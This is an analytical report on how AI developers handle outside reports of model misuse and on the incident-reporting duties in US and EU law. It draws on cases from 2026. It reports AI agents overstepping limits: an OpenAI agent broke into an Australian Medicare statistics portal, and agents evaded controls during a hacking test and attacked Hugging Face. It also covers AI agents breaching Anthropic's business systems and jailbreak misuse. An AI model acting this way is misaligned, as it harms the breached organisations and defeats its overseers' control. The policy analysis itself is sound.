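Casar objected in particular to Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incidents. He wrote that nobody outside the company could evaluate this while it withheld the logs. He also complained that Anthropic hadn't answered when asked whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July. By then OpenAI had admitted that one of its teams had seen such activity in May, and Casar asked Anthropic to publish a report of comparable depth.

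Anthropic said in July that it couldn't release more transcripts because it had to protect the affected organisations. That is a good reason not to publish them all, since they may show how to break into a particular company, but a weaker reason to withhold them from an independent examiner, or from congressional staff who agree to keep them confidential.

Anthropic did some of this in September. It published the transcript of the PyPI attack and signed an agreement that gives METR access to its employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also reported that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had disclosed in July. Anthropic tested this itself, so Casar's objection still applies until METR or somebody else repeats the test.

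Casar had also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and a week later it announced a fourth. Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts in August but doesn't appear to have said on which day, so outsiders can't tell whether it already knew of a fourth incident when it replied to Congress on 24 August.

### The Medicare portal: a notice 84 days later

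OpenAI searched its own records and discovered a break-in at an Australian government agency, but handled the notice badly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

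OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the access to 18 June, 84 days before the email. That is the date in UTC. The break-in happened on 19 June in Canberra, which makes the delay 83 days by Australian time.

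OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. in an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff saw it about 35 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The government caused some of that delay, but OpenAI could have shortened it by telephoning one of those bodies. An AI company's report that its model has broken into a government system shouldn't have to wait behind tips from the public.

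Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable" (Gulf News, *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’*, 2026). On 29 September, OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have notified the government sooner and worked with it more closely (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). It promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force (The Straits Times, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, 2026). It also agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026).

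The 84 days combine two failures. For up to 55 days, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, and it found out only by searching an enormous number of records. For at least 29 more days, it knew and didn't tell the agency. The second delay is much harder to excuse, because the flaw was apparently still open when Services Australia tested it in September, and another attacker could have used it in the meantime. OpenAI could have sent the agency a short warning in August and the details later, even if it had many findings to verify at once. Anthropic, which had only three findings to verify in July, contacted the victims it could reach within three days of finding the incidents.

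## Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026: a dispute with the people who report

In October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had broken into some of Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral entered business systems rather than a model, so this wasn't unauthorised use in the sense of the earlier cases. But the two companies then argued about whether Cathedral had behaved properly, and a developer can easily have the same argument with someone who reports misuse of its models.

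### Two accounts of one break-in

Cathedral's founders are four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the US government's short-lived cost-cutting body. Their account comes from a draft report that the Washington Post reviewed for an article on 26 October. *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* (Wright, 2026) reported that a week later Cathedral's website showed only its name and its X profile had no posts. Anthropic's account comes from a spokesperson's comments to the Post and an X post by Logan Graham, who leads its cybersecurity work.

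Cathedral wrote that its agents needed less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. They got in through flaws in other companies' business software. According to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. This access included business contact details for customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached its source code, its models' trained parameters or users' conversations with Claude.

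Graham wrote that the hack had taken "several days". Both this and Cathedral's figure of 12 hours may be right, because Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The 12 hours would then cover only the part that worked. The shorter time is more useful for judging how exposed the business software was, and the longer one for judging how much effort the whole attack took.

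An Anthropic spokesperson also told the Post that "our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us," according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). The spokesperson said Anthropic had shut off the access "the same day" and had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

It isn't clear which day that was. If Anthropic shut off the access on the day of the flag, it may have stopped the break-in without outside help. If it waited until the day of Cathedral's report, the flag may have gone unread until then. OpenAI's alerts in June show that a flag can achieve very little. The word "some" implies that the monitoring missed the rest. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing the times of the flag, the report and the shut-off, none of which would help another attacker.

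Anthropic made two complaints about Cathedral. Graham called its approach "unusual and out of scope" for the bug bounty, because it relied on flaws in other companies' products. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. According to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, Cathedral replied that it had accessed the absolute minimum of data, in line with best practice in security research.

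That reply doesn't really answer either complaint. Researchers who read very little data may still have broken into a system they had no permission to test, or left things out of their report. But Anthropic hasn't said publicly what Cathedral left out, so outsiders can't judge whether the omission was serious or just a few failed login attempts.

Both companies also had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI-based security, and investors had valued it at $1.4 billion within months of its founding. Anthropic had customers to reassure. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the coding company Cognition, gave the most useful outside opinion after reviewing the draft at the Post's invitation. A Chinese-language summary of the Post's article, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), reports that he thought the researchers had found a significant problem.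 He considered connected third-party software a general risk, but thought Anthropic could have managed it better.

Anthropic acted on the report. According to 凤凰网, it briefed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it. It doesn't appear to have threatened to sue. Its public criticism of Cathedral is harder to assess. If Cathedral broke the rules, saying nothing would have encouraged others to ignore them. But a researcher who expects a public accusation may go to a newspaper first. Anthropic would have done better to deal with the finding and its complaint separately, and to give enough detail about the complaint for people to evaluate it.

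OpenAI took a different approach to the same people. On 2 November it announced that Cathedral would help test its defences, and that it was "more than quadrupling" its rewards for critical findings. Wright noted that this might refer to an increase OpenAI had announced the year before. The comparison isn't quite fair to Anthropic, because OpenAI could agree the rules with Cathedral in advance and didn't have to explain a break-in by Cathedral. OpenAI could also easily thank Gambit, which hadn't entered its systems.

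### How coordinated disclosure works in software

Security researchers customarily report software flaws through a procedure called coordinated disclosure. The researcher describes the flaw privately to the company or volunteers who maintain the software. They agree on a deadline, the maintainer writes a patch, and the researcher publishes the details once users have had time to install it or the deadline has passed. Secrecy keeps the flaw from attackers in the meantime, and the deadline stops the maintainer from ignoring it for years.

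Anthropic follows this procedure when it finds flaws in other people's software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets out shorter periods for flaws the company reports from January 2027.

| Stage | Until the end of 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days after the report | 30 days |
| Publication of any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
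| Bringing in an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Full technical details after a patch is available | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publication of a flaw that attackers are already exploiting | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic says it made the change because AI models can now help write patches, and because other models are increasingly likely to find a flaw that one model has found, so keeping it secret for 90 days protects users less than it used to. Anthropic will still agree to longer periods for flaws that are slow to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure.

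Even in software, many flaws remain unpatched long after they are reported. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some of the reports were presumably recent, so the final share should be higher. But a deadline is only useful if the person who sets it is prepared to publish, and Anthropic had let some serious flaws pass its own 90-day deadline without publishing them. In November it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

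### Why misuse of a model fits badly

The procedure depends on somebody being able to write a patch. When a stranger is using a contractor's login, the developer can disable the login in minutes, so a 30-day deadline would be far too long. Even seven days is too long when the owner of a stolen key is paying for the use. Jailbreak prompts, by contrast, may never be safe to publish, because the developer may block one wording and leave dozens of others that work. A researcher can still publish an account of the misuse, including its dates and effects, that leaves out the prompts.

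The evidence is also more sensitive than a description of a software bug. Gambit's files came from an attacker who had stolen Mexican tax records, and Permiso's logs contained strangers' sexual conversations. Sending all of it to a developer gives another company a copy of other people's private data. Often the outsider could send only the request times and details that identify the account, and the developer could look for the rest in its own logs.

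This won't work if the developer has kept no logs. The outsider may have the only copy of the evidence, and deleting sensitive data promptly, as researchers are usually advised to do, would destroy it. It would be better for the outsider to keep the files encrypted, tell the developer they exist and agree on who may open them.

Journalists are in a different position from researchers. Most ask a company for comment before they publish, but they owe it no delay, and the time they allow may depend more on a rival's story than on how long containment takes. They may also have promised to protect a source, and they can't properly accept a reward from a company they cover. A developer has no right to insist that a journalist wait, but it can ask, and it has a decent case if it can explain that the route is still open and that the story would show others how to use it.

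An outsider may also not know who should receive the report. The attacker in Mexico used models from two companies, and Permiso's stolen key involved a cloud provider as well as a developer. Telling only one company may leave the other unaware for weeks.

### The proposal by Longpre and colleagues

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI that would deal with some of these problems. Longpre's group included specialists in security, machine learning, law and policy.

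They want outsiders to use a standard report that would help developers reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is. The report identifies the system and version, describes what happened and explains which of the developer's policies it violates. In a report about a person misusing a model, the most useful entries would probably be the times of the requests and any account details. A standard form would also make a serious warning less likely to look like every other email in the inbox, as OpenAI's did at Services Australia.

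They also want developers to run disclosure programmes that cover much more than security bugs and include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who investigate and report flaws under stated rules. A researcher who checks whether a jailbreak works has to send the sort of prompt that gets accounts closed, and losing the account can end the research even without a lawsuit.

Finally, they propose shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone it affects. Jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, so a researcher who finds one may have to contact half a dozen developers, each with its own form and rules. The researcher would instead report once, to a central coordinator. Such a system would have suited the Mexican case well.

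Shared routing increases the risk of leaks, because every additional recipient could leak a working jailbreak or a victim's data. A coordinator could reduce this risk by sending each company only what concerns its own models and telling the rest that a report exists. Companies may also hesitate to let a rival learn about their failures. That reluctance deserves less sympathy than the concern about leaks, but it may well be the bigger obstacle.

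### Which reports the developers invite

OpenAI moved some way towards a broader programme in March 2026, when it launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause harm without being conventional security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers, for example, text that hijacks another user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. The table applies OpenAI's published rules to discoveries like those in the earlier cases.

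| What the outsider has found | Where OpenAI's rules direct it |
|---|---|
| A way to reach a model or feature that an account has no permission to use | The older Security Bug Bounty |
| A way for banned users to get back in | The Safety Bug Bounty |
| A jailbreak | Out of scope, apart from occasional private programmes on particular harms |
| Files showing that someone used a model to attack a government | Not among the listed categories of the Safety Bug Bounty. The encrypted form for security incidents is probably the closest fit. |

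The last row matters most for outside reports of misuse. A bounty pays people for finding weaknesses that OpenAI can fix, but Gambit's discovery was about a particular attacker. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws outside its categories, but only if they lead directly to harm and the report includes specific steps to fix them.

OpenAI says that information sent through its encrypted form "must be shared unconditionally". It has a reason for this rule, since it may need to pass a report to the police or a victim without first asking permission. But, read literally, the rule prevents a researcher from asking for a publication date, or a journalist from asking OpenAI not to try to identify a source. They would do better to agree terms with someone at the company before sending the evidence.

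People who report ordinary software flaws get clearer terms. OpenAI offers to credit them by name or alias in its public notices, and may also pay those who report through the bounty. On its security page, OpenAI welcomes hackers "acting in good faith", but its announcement of the Safety Bug Bounty contains no promise not to sue or ban participants.

Anthropic's bug bounty invites outsiders to test its systems, and its disclosure deadlines apply to flaws it reports to others. Neither is designed for someone who has evidence of misuse, though Anthropic has acted on such evidence from Gambit, Permiso and others. A security firm can probably find the right person at Anthropic without a special form, but the owner of a small business whose server has been wrecked may not know where to start.

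### Can a safe harbour shelter intruders?

A promise not to sue could protect the wrong people. An intruder who gets caught could claim to have been doing research, and the attacker in Mexico gave Claude much the same excuse. A well-meaning researcher can also do damage, or read far more private data than the finding required.

The protection usually depends on conduct. Rules for security research commonly require people to test only the systems the company has listed, avoid damage, take no more data than they need to prove the flaw, and report it promptly. They also forbid demanding money in return for silence. The Mexican attacker would have broken nearly all of these rules. A company can check most of them against its logs without guessing anyone's motives.

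Cathedral is a harder case. It reported what it had found and told the suppliers about the flaws in their software, which an ordinary intruder wouldn't do. But if Anthropic is right that Cathedral also tested systems outside the programme and gave an incomplete account of its work, a strict safe harbour wouldn't cover it. A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it, and Anthropic couldn't have given permission on behalf of its suppliers. A supplier whose servers the agents had entered could still have sued, and a prosecutor could still have brought charges.

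Much therefore depends on who decides whether a researcher followed the rules. In an earlier paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues criticised Anthropic and Meta for reserving that decision to themselves. A developer embarrassed by a report has an incentive to find a violation. The paper suggested giving researchers an independent review when they appeal against an account suspension, and letting trusted bodies such as universities vouch for them beforehand. Vouching would do little for someone who comes across misuse by accident, as Gambit did, so the independent review is more useful here.

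A reviewer could resolve much of the Cathedral dispute by comparing Cathedral's logs with Anthropic's. Cathedral used AI agents, which can log every command they run, and Anthropic has the logs of the systems the agents entered. If Cathedral handed over its complete log, the reviewer could see what Cathedral had left out of its report and whether it had opened more files than it needed to.

The penalty can also vary with the violation. A developer could refuse to pay a reward for work outside the programme's scope and still promise not to sue, as long as the researcher caused no damage and reported everything. It should withdraw that promise if the researcher conceals part of the intrusion, because it can't close a route it doesn't know about.

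## What the law requires after an outside report

A developer that confirms an outside report of unauthorised use may have to report the incident to a government. Laws on AI models rarely require this, because they mostly cover incidents that have already hurt people or done serious damage. Older laws on personal data and listed companies are more likely to apply. If the forum members who accessed Claude Mythos Preview did only what they said, Anthropic probably had nothing to report under the AI laws in force at the time.

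### The AI laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents. Their thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and only very large training runs reach them.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
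| Who must report | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | Much the same developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Which events | Death or injury after someone reaches the model's parameters or the developer loses control of it, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Wording close to California's | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights |
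| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

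California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to report unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) to the state only if the access results in death or bodily injury. Even if someone copied the entire model, this rule would not require a report until a person was hurt. The rule also doesn't cover someone who only sends prompts, because that person hasn't accessed the weights.

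The law also defines catastrophic harm narrowly, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. In the Mexican campaign, a person chose the targets and sent about a thousand prompts, so the cyberattack category probably wouldn't cover it, however much damage it did.

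A developer can still violate SB 53 through its response to an incident it didn't have to report. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents and how it protects unreleased weights. It also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A careless press statement about unauthorised use of a restricted model could therefore create more legal risk in California than the unauthorised use itself.

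Members of the public may also report a critical safety incident directly to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The state's public-records law doesn't apply to these reports, and the annual summary the office will send the governor and legislature from 2027 will be anonymised, so a journalist is unlikely to learn from the state whether a developer reported a particular incident.

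The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 listed unauthorised use of a frontier model as a safety incident if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the legislature agreed to changes, which she approved on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the changes aligned the act with California's law. They appear to have removed unauthorised use from the list.

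The fines also fell from their original maximums, which IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts with California's 15 days. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. IRMI, a risk-management publisher, notes that the act gives private individuals no right to sue.

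Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), also says that a developer may describe the limits of what it knows when reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified. This is sensible for open-weight models such as Meta's Llama.

Illinois followed with its own AI safety law in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), developers there will have 72 hours to report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that begin a year later for large developers.

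The AI Act has a lower threshold than the American laws, because a single death or serious damage to property can meet it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps companies show they are complying, sets deadlines for what counts as "without undue delay".

| Incident | Time for the first report, once the developer is aware of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
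| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Companies that sign the code also agree to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these deadlines. Meta didn't sign. It still has to obey the act, but it has more room to argue about what counts as undue delay.

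The five-day deadline is hard to reconcile with the act's definition of a serious incident, which lists harms that might follow from a cybersecurity breach but not the breach itself. A developer whose weights have been stolen could argue that nothing reportable has happened yet. A signatory would be unwise to rely on this argument, because the code specifically mentions theft of weights.

### Federal law in the United States

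No federal law appears to require AI developers in general to report misuse of their models. A 2022 law gives critical-infrastructure companies 72 hours to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA, but it depends on regulations that CISA hadn't finished at the start of 2026. Those regulations would determine whether the law applies to any AI developer.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order that, according to IAPP, relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress could override one or a court could strike one down, but neither seems to have happened to these laws by early December 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in late October 2026, compares all three states' laws as enacted legislation.

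SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California may let developers comply with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. A developer could then make one report rather than two, but failing to meet the federal rule would also violate SB 53.

### Personal data, network security and listed companies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies if an intruder has seen, taken, changed or destroyed other people's personal data. The company that decides why and how to use the data, called the controller, has 72 hours to notify a data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. The fine for failing to notify can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed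 extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring controllers to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches.

An AI developer is usually the controller for its consumer accounts. When a business customer sends personal data to a model, the customer is usually the controller and the developer is a processor, which handles the data on the customer's behalf. The developer then has to tell the customer about a breach without undue delay, and the customer notifies the authority. US states have their own breach laws. Since January 2026, California has required companies to tell affected residents within 30 days, but only about breaches of certain kinds of data, such as unencrypted social security numbers.

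The EU's NIS2 directive covers network security in particular industries. It lists cloud and data-centre companies but not AI developers, though a developer that sells access to models over the internet might count as a cloud provider. A company under NIS2 has to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. For cloud providers, an incident is significant if, among other things, it could let someone take the company's trade secrets, so the theft of model weights would almost certainly qualify.

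US securities law requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies must assess the incident without unreasonable delay, so they can't extend the deadline by delaying the decision. The rule covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, so an intrusion through a vendor's systems could count.

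This rule already applies to Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, and would apply to Anthropic once it listed its shares. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported on 26 October that federal regulators wanted Anthropic's executives to testify. Anthropic was pitching its share offering to investors that day. A company selling shares for the first time must not omit material facts from its prospectus, so an unexplained intrusion could matter before the listing too.

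### When a developer becomes "aware"

A 72-hour deadline can expire later than a 15-day one if it starts later. The start of most of these deadlines depends on what the developer knows, and a call from a newspaper may provide anything from a rumour to proof.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its breach notification guidelines that a controller is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a first tip from an individual, a media organisation or another source, the controller may investigate for a short time before the notification period starts. The board sets no number of hours for this investigation but expects the controller to start as soon as possible and only to establish whether a breach occurred. The full investigation comes later, and the controller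 can send its findings to the authority in stages.

Suppose a reporter emails a developer at 10 a.m. on Monday to say that strangers have been reading customers' conversations. Engineers confirm it from the logs at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, so the company has until 3 p.m. on Friday to notify. If the reporter had attached several customers' real conversations, the email itself might have been clear evidence of a breach. The board's guidelines treat a company as aware once someone gives it such evidence, so the deadline would then be 10 a.m. on Thursday.

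If the email sits unread in the press office until Wednesday, the developer could argue that it was not aware until then, but it would have trouble showing that it began investigating as soon as possible. Under the guidelines, companies should have internal procedures that get such information to the right people.

The AI laws are less explicit about allowing time to investigate. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but doesn't define discovery. A developer could argue that discovery requires knowing every element of the incident, including that someone was injured, while a prosecutor could argue that convincing evidence is enough. No court seems to have decided this, and it may rarely matter given the 15 days allowed.

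An outside report will matter more in Illinois, where Skadden reports that the 72 hours run from when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred. This is probably a lower standard than the reasonable certainty the European board asks for. A bare accusation wouldn't meet it, but screenshots that match the developer's logs might, even if the company's lawyers wanted more time. New York's original bill used the same test, but Governor Hochul's office has said the final version gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident occurred. A developer would be safest planning for the earlier starting point in both states.

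The EU code's reporting deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and the code covers cases in which the developer only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm. This starting point matters in OpenAI's July incident because the company knew by 16 July that an unidentified AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, but didn't connect the attack to its own models until 20 July. If the incident counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, the first report was due by 25 July. A regulator might argue for an earlier date, since some of OpenAI's staff had already seen its agents take over an internal server. The code doesn't settle whether a company "knows" something when different teams each hold part of it, which is an old problem in corporate law.

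Weak monitoring can delay all of these deadlines. A developer that spots a theft the same night has to report it within days. If another developer has poor logs and first learns of an identical theft from a newspaper four months later, its reporting period starts only then.

The careless company gains less from this in Europe than in California. The GDPR requires security measures that can promptly establish whether a breach has happened, so a regulator can penalise the weak monitoring itself. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity and obliges developers to keep track of serious incidents. The code also lists police reports, news stories and social media as sources on incidents that signatories should consider, so they can't easily justify ignoring a journalist. In California, a large developer has to follow its own framework for identifying incidents, but because it writes that framework,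 it can keep the terms vague and hard to break.

A vendor may know about unauthorised use before the developer does. Under the European board's guidelines, a controller becomes aware when its processor informs it, not when the processor finds out. The AI laws don't address whether a vendor's knowledge counts as the developer's. Developers could reduce the delay by contract, for instance by requiring vendors to report any suspicion within 24 hours. This wouldn't have helped with Mythos Preview if the only person at the contractor who knew was the one sharing the access.

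### One case under every law

Take Alder, the invented developer from the first section. A few outsiders use a contractor's login to query a restricted Alder model for two weeks. They take no weights and cause no known harm, and then a newspaper calls Alder about the access. Suppose that this happens in 2028, when all the laws above should be in force, and that Alder is a large, publicly listed developer that has customers in Europe and has signed the EU code.

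| Law | On these facts | If someone stole the weights | If the outsiders saw other people's personal data | If they damaged a third party's systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No report | No report unless someone dies or is injured | No report | Only if the harm is catastrophic and fits the listed causes |
| AI Act and code | Probably no report | Within 5 days | Possibly, within 15 days | Within 2 to 15 days if the harm is serious |
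| GDPR | No report | Probably no report | Within 72 hours, unless risk to people is unlikely | The third party reports its own data breach |
| NIS2, if it covers Alder | Probably no report | Warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 | Possibly the same | The third party reports if NIS2 covers it |
| US securities law | Only if material | Within four business days of deciding it is material | Only if material | Only if material |

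On the original facts, Alder probably doesn't have to report to any authority. The outsiders sent prompts to a model, and nobody suffered any of the harms that the AI laws list. The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches comes closest to applying. A breach by a few strangers with a shared login is probably not serious enough, but the AI Office might disagree if Alder had restricted the model because it could help attackers, and Alder could call the office to ask.

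Each "no" in the table depends on facts Alder has to check. The newspaper's source may say the group built websites, but Alder's logs could show an hour of attempts to break into a bank. The contractor's login may also have displayed earlier conversations containing people's names and medical details. If the logs expire before anyone looks, Alder can't honestly say that no duty arose. It should preserve the logs on the day of the call and write down why it decided not to report. For personal data breaches, the GDPR requires such a record even when the company doesn't have to notify anyone.

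Stolen weights produce the biggest disagreement between the laws. Alder would have five days under the EU code and perhaps only one under NIS2, while California would require no report unless the theft led to death or injury. Yet whoever has the weights can remove the model's safeguards and run it where Alder can't watch. An authority that heard about the theft only after an injury would have lost its best chance to prevent one. (The GDPR could also apply if the weights themselves contained personal data, which European regulators consider possible.)

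In practice, the exposure of personal data is the fact most likely to change what the law requires. Chat logs contain a lot of personal data, and users of a shared account can often see past conversations. Exposure would also be the quickest fact to confirm, because the newspaper might already have screenshots.

If the outsiders used the model to damage someone else's systems, Alder might have to report it to the AI Office within two days. None of the AI laws appears to require Alder to tell the victim. OpenAI could have met every deadline in the table and still left Services Australia to find its late-night email. The victim would have to do most of the reporting, and might not know that an AI model was involved.

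Alder may have promised more in its contracts than the law requires. Business customers often require notice of security incidents within a day or two, and their contracts may define an incident more broadly than any statute does.

### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have fined a developer under an AI law for failing to report an incident. Officials have mostly dealt with models that broke out of tests, not people who misused models, but their inquiries will affect both kinds of case.

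*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California decided the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't meet SB 53's threshold. The decision is easy to understand under most of the law's definition, since nobody died and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. It is more arguable under the category for deceptive models, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents evaded controls during a test of their hacking ability, which wasn't meant to test whether they would deceive OpenAI.

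The European Commission has gone further by sending OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. Its AI Office did so after judging the documents they had voluntarily provided about their incidents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* adds that the office asked about protection against theft of the models by people or other AI systems. These questions apply equally to an unauthorised person using a contractor's login and to an escaped AI agent.

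Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had asked the companies whether the break-ins affected any organisations based in the EU, and said it was still assessing their replies.

The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*, also excludes models used for research or prototyping before that point. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore asks whether the act covers a model that escapes a test.

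Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the interview, also reports the reply of an unnamed Commission official, who accepted that the Commission won't enforce the act during testing but argued that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

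The comparison helps explain why the Commission wants the power, but it is weaker evidence that the act grants it. The act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase refers to testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI meant to test its models on Hugging Face. The Commission would have an easier case where the model was already on sale in Europe, because the developer's duties to assess and reduce its risks had already begun. The hardest case is probably the second OpenAI model in the July attack, which the company never planned to release. Stanciuc reports another route, treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but Scannell's objection would apply there too.

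If unauthorised users reach an unreleased model through a contractor that is evaluating it, the developer can make the same argument, that the model wasn't yet on the EU market and so the act's reporting duty didn't apply. If that argument were accepted, the duty would not cover some of the models that developers have most reason to guard.

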